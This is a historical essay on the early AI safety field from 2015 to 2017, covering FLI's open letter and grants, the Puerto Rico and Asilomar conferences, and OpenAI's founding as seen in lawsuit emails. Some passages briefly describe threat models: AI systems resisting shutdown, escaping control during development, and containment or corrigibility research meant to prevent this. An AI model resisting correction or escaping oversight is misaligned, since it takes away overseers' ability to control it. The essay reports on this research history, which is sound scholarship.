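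In the short term, security means keeping intruders out. The paper mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that came to light in 2014. In the long term, the threat might be the AI system itself. If researchers cannot be sure of a system's goals, they may want to run it in a "container" that limits its effects on the outside world. A container that holds any possible AI may be too hard to build, so the paper suggests designing the system and its container together, with each accounting for the other's weaknesses.

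Control starts from the assumption that something has already gone wrong: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" An everyday example is getting a self-driving car to hand the wheel back to a person in time. The long-term example is the off switch that Tallinn had described. The paper proposes research on corrigible systems, such as work on utility functions that give a machine no reason to resist shutdown.

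### What the signatures committed people to

A researcher who cared only about self-driving cars and buggy software could sign this agenda in good faith. Much of it extended existing work in computer science, and the paper presented the long-term half as a precaution. It argued that few researchers would say with confidence that human-level AI had a negligible chance of arriving in the foreseeable future, and that this was reason enough for a modest investment in safety, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. On the intelligence explosion, the paper mainly quoted others, including a panel that Horvitz and Selman had chaired for AAAI in 2008 and 2009. The quotation included the panel's "overall skepticism" about the idea.

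The coalition was wide because signatories did not have to accept the darker predictions about AI. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed the letter even though he had used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to dismiss those predictions. The same year, he told The New Yorker that he wanted to see evidence before worrying about superhuman machines.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was similarly careful in his two articles. In the CRASSH version, written in the week of the letter, he called human-level AI potentially "the most transformative invention in human history", a view he attributed to Stephen Hawking and others. In the later version, for FLI's readers, he wrote "most transformative and potentially risky invention".

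Some of the press reported the letter as a warning about killer machines anyway, which annoyed a writer for *Popular Science*. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a summary on the site Slashdot, malachiorion (2015) accused technology reporters of deliberately misreading the letter's purpose.

GiveWell's staff were also unsure whether the signatories saw loss of control over advanced AI as a problem worth research. They argued that both possibilities were worrying. If the signatories did, then well-qualified people shared the concern. If they did not, they had signed a document that raised the issue but had not commented on it publicly, which suggested that the people best placed to examine it were not doing so. The second part of this argument is weak, because a signatory could have thought about loss of control, judged it remote, and still seen no need to add a disclaimer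 to a letter mostly about other things.

The letter placed no obligations on the labs and did not ask them to hire safety researchers, spend a share of their budgets on safety, slow down or let outsiders inspect their work. As a commitment, it was far weaker than the contract for a safety board that DeepMind had signed with Google. FLI later asked for much more in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

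### Whether the meeting made safety respectable

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its director later that year, arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious danger. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that he instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus", and he called the conference the turning point for the field. By his count, fewer than five people in the world had worked full-time a year earlier on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Conn gives a similar account for FLI and adds that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety before the meeting.

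FLI and MIRI both had an interest in the story, since FLI was reviewing its own success and MIRI published its account the day before it opened a fundraising campaign. Their claim is still plausible. A young researcher who privately worries about advanced AI may keep quiet for fear that senior colleagues will think it foolish, and those colleagues may keep quiet for the same reason. A list of names that includes Hinton, Norvig and the president of AAAI can end this taboo even if it changes nobody's opinion. It could also help a manager at a lab justify hiring for safety to sceptical colleagues.

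But opinion was already changing. The AAAI panel at Asilomar had ended in scepticism, but deep learning transformed the field between that meeting and the one in Puerto Rico. Russell told The New Yorker that nearly all his contemporaries had seen progress they did not expect. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who would be in San Juan that January, predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cited this progress when explaining the letter's timing.

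Some of the developments that MIRI saw as results of the conference had begun before it. One was the first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, which took place later that January, but academics plan such workshops months in advance. Stanford had already announced a hundred-year study of AI that listed loss of control among its topics. The Puerto Rico conference is more likely to have led to a symposium on the social impact of machine learning, held in December 2015 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Three people from FLI helped to organise the symposium, and its final panel discussed long-term research.

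Many researchers remained unpersuaded. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". A *Popular Science* article claimed that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted the article in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post he wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, to rebut such claims.

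Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the objection that came closest to answering the research priorities paper. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might become real in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. This challenges the comparison with home insurance, since a small chance of fire justifies buying insurance only if a policy is available. The paper's best reply was its list of problems. Researchers could study one of them, the vacuum cleaner's flaw, with the machines they had in 2015, though no one knew whether the solutions would carry over to far more capable systems.

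The conference probably did little to change the views of DeepMind's leaders, who had asked Google for a safety board a year earlier and were among the hosts. It could have mattered more to the researchers under them and to those at labs whose leaders had shown less interest in safety. It showed them that respected people shared the concern, and it gave them a list of problems described in their own field's terms. Deep learning would likely have made safety a normal topic eventually, but perhaps a few years later and with less influence from the AI risk community's agenda.

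### Asilomar, 2017

FLI held a sequel at Asilomar in January 2017, with money from Open Philanthropy, Musk, Tallinn and others. By then the labs had their own safety researchers. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel on technical research with Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Legg and Krakovna of DeepMind, and Soares of MIRI. Christiano, by then at OpenAI, gave a talk, and Ng discussed automation and work. Although the launch of OpenAI had strained their relationship, Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel about superintelligence.

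The taboo had not entirely disappeared by 2017, when, according to Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), one of the conference's most popular talks was about breaking it. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety research from his professor, then found out that the professor was secretly doing the same. Alexander thought the conference was wildly successful at making everyone believe that everyone else valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

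The participants also voted on a set of draft principles, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Alexander called most of the drafts "generic platitudes". One principle is that designers should be able to ensure that highly autonomous systems will act in line with human values. Another is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted that one, but he complained in Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman machines and distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. A resolution in the California Legislature, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), later recited the principles.

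## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants

Elon Musk's $10 million donation to FLI became public on 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them. CSER (2015), which Musk advised, reported that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

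FLI gave the money to universities, non-profits and independent researchers, not to AI labs. The grants could therefore affect labs' safety work only indirectly, by helping to train researchers, produce results and make safety research respectable.

### From the call to the awards

FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January (Future of Life Institute, *Grants Timeline*, 2015). Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set out the terms. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in this first round, on projects lasting up to three years. A small group of researchers could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a new centre for AI policy and forecasting for up to $1.5 million. Proposals had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became much more capable, but it also accepted work on near-term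 problems that looked like a first step.

The call closely followed the research priorities paper and used the same four headings for computer science. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to fund research that ordinary funders would pass over. In its answers to applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI warned against "fishing for money", meaning presenting an existing research programme so that it appeared to fit the theme.

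Nearly 300 applicants sent short proposals by 1 March. They requested $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Outside experts, mostly professors, screened the proposals, and FLI invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. More experts reviewed these, a panel made the final choice in late June, and FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July. This schedule was fast for a new programme and caused some trouble for applicants.

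### Reconciling the totals

Musk contributed $6 million and Open Philanthropy $1,186,000, for a total of $7,186,000. FLI announced awards of "about $7 million" and later gave the figure as $7.1 million in its annual report. But the 37 awards listed in that report add up to $6,704,830, and FLI's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million.

The terms of Musk's donation probably explain part of the gap. FLI had to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If one-year projects took $300,000 of the first year's money, three-year projects would get the remaining $1.7 million that year and the same amount in each of the next two. FLI would then have spent $5.4 million and had $600,000 it could not use. Open Philanthropy's money eased this problem but may not have removed it. FLI also had to pay administrative costs, including peer review, which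 may explain some of the rest of the gap.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now counts 34 grants in its archive of the 2015 programme, not 37. The lower figure may reflect grants that FLI later reduced or ended, since it renewed multi-year grants one year at a time and had warned that some would shrink or stop. FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas proved most promising. It made ten more grants in a 2018 round, but it is unclear how much of Musk's money funded them.

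### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015. In its account of the grant, it describes FLI's call for proposals as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety, and so an unusual chance to help build a field early. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After attending the panel's June meeting, it chose an amount that would fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

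It had little reason to expect someone else to fill the gap, because Musk had capped his contribution from the start. It also worried that good researchers whose proposals failed only for lack of money might give up on safety altogether.

About eighteen months after the projects began, Open Philanthropy wrote in a follow-up that a major reason for considering the grant was the hope that FLI would let a potential funder take part in the process. FLI did so, and Amodei joined the review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. Lempel helped redesign budgets, partly by spreading shorter projects over three years to suit Musk's terms. About ten projects would probably have lost some value without his help.

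About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though FLI might still have funded some of them by giving other projects less. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified his time.

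The follow-up relies on the opinions of Lempel and Daniel Dewey. Dewey had co-written the research priorities paper and helped FLI run the grant round before Open Philanthropy hired him, so he was partly evaluating his own work. His assessment was still fairly restrained. He thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed to him good enough that Open Philanthropy would have considered funding them directly, and unlikely to have happened without FLI. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway.

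### Who received the money

The list of awards in FLI's annual report can be sorted by recipient as follows.

| Recipient | Awards | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| University research projects | 25 | $3,920,643 |
| Oxford and Cambridge policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 |
| MIRI, including AI Impacts | 2 | $299,310 |
| Individuals funded through other non-profits | 3 | $219,750 |
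| IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute | 1 | $196,650 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | 1 | $119,670 |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 |

Most of the money went to academics outside the AI risk community, some of them very senior. Thomas Dietterich was president of AAAI, Manuela Veloso had been president before him, and Francesca Rossi headed the other large international AI society. Their standing made them good people to fund if FLI wanted to make safety respectable. The three received $675,000 in total for work on AI systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar, explain their decisions, and follow ethical principles when they make decisions jointly with people.

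The community's own institutions still received over a quarter of the total. The policy centre was a joint project of FHI and CSER. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (University of Oxford, 2015) put the centre's award at £1 million and predicted that FHI would become the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that $49,310 from FLI and a smaller grant from FHI would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

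Donors, judges and recipients overlapped. Russell, the priorities paper's lead author, won the largest project grant, $342,727. Jacob Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy and received $88,050 for a summer programme. Outside reviewers reduced the risk of favouritism, but the field was so small that FLI could hardly have avoided every overlap.

### What the technical projects tried to do

Paul Christiano, who was still a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a project described in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). The project started from the drawbacks of two ways of running a capable AI system. A system that needs a person to approve every decision is safe but slow, and the delay becomes a bigger drawback as the system gets better. A system that pursues a goal by itself is fast, but the goal may be wrong or incomplete.

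Christiano proposed that the system should do what its operator would have done if the operator had been involved. For example, a system that orders supplies for a hospital would predict which order the manager would have placed and place it, rather than ask about each order or simply minimise cost. Christiano planned to study two difficulties with this approach. The system might predict the manager wrongly, and some decisions might be too complicated for the manager to judge, so even a perfect prediction would be a poor guide.

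MIRI's $250,000 project, led by Benja Fallenstein, was more abstract. Fallenstein's group wanted to improve its simple mathematical models of a corrigible agent, one with no incentive to resist correction. It also planned to study what happens to an agent's goal when its model of the world improves. If programmers had defined the goal in terms of objects that no longer appear in the model, the agent would need some way to work out what the goal refers to.

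MIRI compared this research to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for rocket motion in 1903, long before anyone could launch a rocket into space. The analogy assumes that the basic theory will apply to whatever machine people eventually build. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA doubted that this was true of a closely related approach, which used mathematical proofs about self-modifying machines. He argued that such proofs ran into logical paradoxes and needed unrealistic assumptions. FLI gave him $196,650 to study how to test these machines as they gained experience.

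Long Ouyang's project was on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a few examples of what the user wants. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, uses a puzzle to show why this is difficult. An experimenter shows someone the strings A, AAA and AAAAA and asks for the rule. Most people answer "an odd number of As". A computer that only checks whether a rule fits the examples may answer "any number of As", which also fits.

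People do better because they consider why the experimenter chose these examples. Suppose that no string is longer than five As and that the experimenter picks three different strings at random from those the rule allows. Under the odd rule there are only three strings, so the experimenter is certain to pick these three. Under the "any number" rule there are five strings and ten ways to choose three, so the chance of picking these three is one in ten. The examples therefore favour the odd rule by ten to one. Ouyang, who received $99,750, wanted to build this kind of reasoning into software so that it would respond to what people meant as well as what they literally said.

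Other projects studied how machines could infer what people want from their behaviour. Russell's project, outlined in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, treated this as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. It had to allow for the limits of human ability, so that a machine would not conclude that people don't care about curing cancer because they haven't done it. Owain Evans at Oxford studied how procrastination and impulsiveness can make people's choices a misleading guide to their preferences.

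### Deep learning and the $100,000 advice

Very few of the projects dealt with deep learning, the method the labs relied on. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to study when a deep network's answer is likely to be wrong, so that a robot could avoid dangerous moves. Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to investigate, partly with deep learning, whether machines could learn moral concepts the way people do. Together, their awards came to about 2 per cent of the total.

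Open Philanthropy thought that FLI's advice on budgets might be partly to blame. After hearing from the first-round reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its call for proposals had given a minimum of about $100,000. Applicants then had to decide whether a small grant was worth writing a long proposal for. Several told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong groups from leading institutions dropped out.

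Open Philanthropy's explanation is a guess, because it never asked the groups why they left. The awards are consistent with it. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, and three of those were for more than $98,000. But companies were also putting a great deal of money into deep learning in 2015, so the field's leading researchers may have had little need for FLI's money. Whatever the cause, the programme offered few safety methods that a lab could apply to its own systems.

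Open Philanthropy also thought other funders would probably have paid for some of the projects, though it doubted this was true of most. It accepted this because it cared more about encouraging researchers to enter the field than about any particular result. By the time of the follow-up, it had also become more concerned that some academics were relabeling work they would have done anyway as safety research. FLI had tried to exclude such work, but reviewers can't easily identify it, especially when the topic is as broad as making AI robust.

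### Grantees who went to the labs

At least two of the 37 lead researchers later did safety research at a lab. Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). Ouyang worked on OpenAI's research into learning from human feedback. Christiano's *Publications* lists two papers on the subject, from 2020 and 2021, that he and Ouyang wrote with others.

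The true number may well be higher, because FLI reported results mainly as papers and events, and its list of awards doesn't include the students and postdoctoral researchers whose salaries the grants could cover. Some grant recipients made their careers outside the AI labs. Russell remained at Berkeley, where Steinhardt is also a professor, according to the Center for AI Safety. Evans directs Truthful AI, an independent research group. Many of the other recipients were established professors with little reason to leave a university for a lab.

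FLI's grant probably did not lead Christiano to join OpenAI. He had been writing about AI before the grant and had attended the Puerto Rico conference. The grant was also only $50,000, less than Open Philanthropy's estimate of what one graduate student would cost for a year. FLI's support could have mattered more to Ouyang, who received his grant through a small non-profit and may have had fewer other sources of funding. But OpenAI's researchers had already published a paper without him in 2019 on training language models from human preferences, and they would probably have continued that work even if he had not been involved.

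The grants also came too late for students who started on them to finish doctorates in time to join DeepMind's safety group or OpenAI at the start. FLI paid out the first money in September 2015, OpenAI launched that December, and DeepMind's group formed in about 2015 and 2016. The grants could have helped more quickly by making the subject respectable. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers in the first year and a half, and the programme supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. In January 2017 FLI also brought the recipients together for two days just before the Asilomar conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018). These effects are hard to separate from those of the open letter, which many of the same people had signed before they could apply for grants.

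Two people on the grantmaking side also joined AI labs. Krakovna of FLI mentioned her recent move to DeepMind in an FLI discussion of the events of 2016, and Amodei, who had judged the proposals, went to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy listed Amodei's closer engagement with AI safety as a possible benefit of the grant, though without much confidence. He was already advising Open Philanthropy when the applications arrived, so serving on the review panel can't have introduced him to the subject.

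## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

Dario Amodei read drafts of two essays by Sam Altman a few months before he judged grant proposals for FLI. Altman, the head of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in and advises start-ups, published the essays on his blog in early 2015. That December, Altman and Musk launched OpenAI, a non-profit AI lab in San Francisco.

### Altman's essays

*Machine intelligence* (Altman, 2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and he made a similar argument, that a machine could wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, much as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without wishing them any harm. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody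 predicted.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". Two of the others, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, also belonged to the AI risk community or worked closely with it. Altman had planned to write only about what to do, but after showing drafts to a few people he decided he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

Altman called for regulation. He wanted governments to monitor companies' progress and fund safety research. Beyond a certain point, they might allow development only on computers with no network connection, and require a person to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidents. He also thought much depended on who built the first superhuman system, and that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

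### The lawsuit and the emails

Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Altman's top deputy of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business, according to the Associated Press (2026). The trial, on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over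 For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk himself had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI (2024) published more to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. Both sides were trying to win, so the selection may be slanted. But the founders wrote the 2015 emails before their dispute began, which makes those emails better evidence of their motives than what they said later.

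*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails in order. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

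A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. A group of seven to ten people would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear how to do that, five overseers would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their pay would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

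Altman was proposing to give Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, a say in OpenAI almost two years before Open Philanthropy made a grant to it. He may have done this because he took the AI risk community seriously, or he may simply have wanted rich people from the technology industry whom he trusted. Gates and Omidyar, whom he also proposed, fit that description too.

By November the plan had changed. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher they were recruiting, would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". He also wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to this rule. In his reply, Musk discussed the company's legal structure but did not address the safety rule.

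The proposed rule resembled the agreement DeepMind had signed with Google, and it had a similar weakness. In June Altman had thought that whoever ran the research should probably stay off the governing board, but now the leading researcher would sit on it. The rule also applied only to release, so it would help if the danger came from other people misusing OpenAI's work. But Altman's essay had described a machine that might escape control during development, and a vote on release could come too late to prevent that. Neither plan included the essay's safeguards, such as isolated computers.

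Safety was even less prominent in the public announcement. On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of its opening paragraphs. Both drafts promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, and neither mentioned safety or danger. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and he and Altman evidently did not expect a warning to attract people.

### Google's lead

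The emails contain far more about Google than about safety research. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

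In 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, once a close friend, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. This account fits their quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015, but by the time of the interview Musk had founded a competing company, xAI, and had reason to present his part in OpenAI as a matter of principle. In his emails from the time of OpenAI's founding, he gave more weight to who would control AI than to whether anyone could control it.

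In a tweet of 3 February 2023, reproduced in full by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky feared AGI and had been attacking the labs in public, so Altman was probably teasing him, at least in part. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the remark about OpenAI as straightforward praise.

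The claim may be true anyway. Altman had absorbed, mostly from Bostrom's book, arguments that Yudkowsky helped to develop. Less directly, Yudkowsky had helped to create the company that OpenAI's founders were afraid of, by introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. According to the abstract of Hagey (2025), *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Thiel and Altman later discussed DeepMind's progress.

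The founders' worry about AI risk is hard to separate from their wish to stop Google from building AGI first. Few people would start a non-profit to stop Google unless they thought AGI could be disastrous in the wrong hands, and the AI risk community had done more than anyone to spread that belief. People who held it still disagreed about whether to build a second lab. Hassabis thought there should be only one, while Altman and Musk wanted another because they did not trust Google.

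### The dispute over openness

At the launch, Altman and Musk promised to share what OpenAI made. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Levy asked whether this would also help someone like Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs in many hands could restrain an occasional bad actor, but that nothing could restrain a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

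Six days later, Scott Alexander published the best-known objection from the AI risk community, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He thought Levy and the founders were discussing the wrong villain, Dr. Evil. He expected that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligence, which he considered worse than Dr. Evil controlling it. He thought the real race was between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes her results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while she is still testing.

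Alexander compared this to an imagined 1920s in which people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a design that anyone can build from Model T parts, and they post the instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembly usually causes an explosion that destroys half the world.

Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions, which he stated openly. The first is a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability within weeks or months, too fast for anyone to adjust. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control without long preparation. If progress is slow and control is easy, he argued, many people will have AIs of similar strength and Altman's plan makes sense, but a monopoly would not be so terrible. Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable, yet competitors caught up while the government threatened to break it up. He concluded that OpenAI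 was accepting a risk of extinction to avoid a much smaller evil.

Alexander was too quick to dismiss the smaller evil, which he imagined as Google taking over the world. He wrote that this didn't frighten him much, but a company or government that nobody could ever remove might do enormous harm. His argument about the race is stronger, though it depends on how far ahead the careful team is. Suppose that making a system safe takes two years. If the nearest careless rival is three years behind, secrecy gives the careful team time to finish, and publishing would lose that time. If the rival is only one year behind, it wins whether or not the careful team publishes. OpenAI had no lead in December 2015. Its publications would do little for Google, which was ahead, but could help everyone behind OpenAI.

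On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender wrote that publishing AI research was no "panacea" and might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who replied within the hour and accepted Alexander's reasoning. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

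This was very different from what Altman had told Levy, but Alexander had not forced the founders to retreat. Altman's June plan had already included discussions about which work to publish, and the November bylaw implied that OpenAI might hold some technology back. The founders also did not keep this reservation entirely to themselves. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted answers for a fact checker at *Wired*, including one that said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

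Sutskever's policy is sensible if progress is gradual. The systems of 2016 could play video games and label photographs. Keeping them secret would have protected nobody, and publication let outside researchers study them, including anyone interested in safety. But his reply was meant to deal with a hard takeoff, in which a lab may not know that it is close until it is too late to stop publishing. Rivals can also keep using early results after a lab closes. Sutskever told Musk that February that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". If a lack of ideas was holding everyone back, publishing them was the most effective way to help a careless competitor.

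His policy also undermined the original case for OpenAI. A lab that ended up keeping its science to itself would hold the kind of concentrated power that Altman and Musk feared at Google, and the public would have to trust its board to share the benefits. Since then AI has improved through many generations of usable systems, which is closer to the gradual case than to Alexander's example of a machine going from cow-level intelligence to engineering around the sun in a month. A sudden jump could still come later. OpenAI became less open, as Sutskever had said it should, and in 2020 it withheld the inner workings of its language model GPT-3 from general release.

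### Yudkowsky's charge

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He thought Musk had turned a question about how to build AI safely into a quarrel over who would own it. Yudkowsky has since linked this disappointment to the Puerto Rico conference, where he had hoped that powerful people were at last starting to take the danger seriously.

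Some of the record supports him. Less than a year after the San Juan conference, DeepMind and OpenAI were bidding for the same researchers, and Altman told Musk that DeepMind was "planning to go to war".

But the cooperation was new and had produced no agreement to share results, limit spending or slow down. Google and Facebook had competed to buy DeepMind two years before OpenAI's launch, and Altman proposed a rival to Google less than five months after the conference. Some contact continued after the launch, with Musk and Hassabis sharing a panel at Asilomar in 2017.

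Readers of the forum LessWrong debated the charge in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One doubted that cooperation would have lasted six years even without OpenAI. Another defended Yudkowsky, arguing that OpenAI had added a second leading lab that had to be coordinated with the first, had encouraged the view that withholding research is bad behavior, and had drawn in new competitors by publishing the methods behind GPT. The same reader conceded that more labs would probably have appeared anyway, and that if a race was inevitable, founding OpenAI might not have been a bad thing. The forum post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* judged OpenAI good for humanity's chances overall, mainly because its helpful but fallible products gave the public something concrete to argue about.

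That last defence rests on things OpenAI did years later, so it cannot show that the founders chose well in 2015. A better answer to Yudkowsky is that cooperation might not have lasted long anyway, because deep learning was becoming profitable and several large companies had the money and the motive to compete. OpenAI probably made the race start sooner and run faster, but Google would probably have had a serious rival even without it.

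If Yudkowsky is right, the AI risk community shares the blame for OpenAI's founding. Musk and Sutskever both attended the San Juan conference, and Altman had learned to fear AI partly from the community's books and advisers.

### Safety staff at the launch

OpenAI started without a safety team. On 11 December 2015, Musk emailed congratulations to Sutskever, Brockman, Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung, Diederik Kingma, Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Trevor Blackwell. All eight were machine learning researchers or engineers, and none worked mainly on safety.

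The founders knew people who could have filled the gap. Some months before the launch, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss starting a lab. Besides Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, the guests included Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks. Amodei, Christiano and Olah were not among the staff Musk congratulated in December.

Safety was not a visible priority in the next round of hiring either. When Brockman asked Musk for advice on offers to two candidates in February 2016, he discussed their scientific standing, their current pay and whether Google would fight to keep them. New researchers were to get a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, so one of them would cost more in a year than MIRI's $250,000 grant from FLI. Musk had told Brockman to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless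 beside Google's spending, and promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually gave $38 million, which was far less than he had promised but almost four times his donation to FLI.

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, about half a year after the launch, and Christiano was there by January 2017. The lab's safety staff was still tiny at the end of 2016. Altman had met both men before OpenAI existed, and Amodei had helped him with the essays. The promises in the emails had not yet produced any safety research, so the AI risk community's clearest contribution to safety work at OpenAI in this period was introducing the lab's founders to people they could later hire.

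## Three papers that joined the outside community's ideas to lab research, 2016 to 2017

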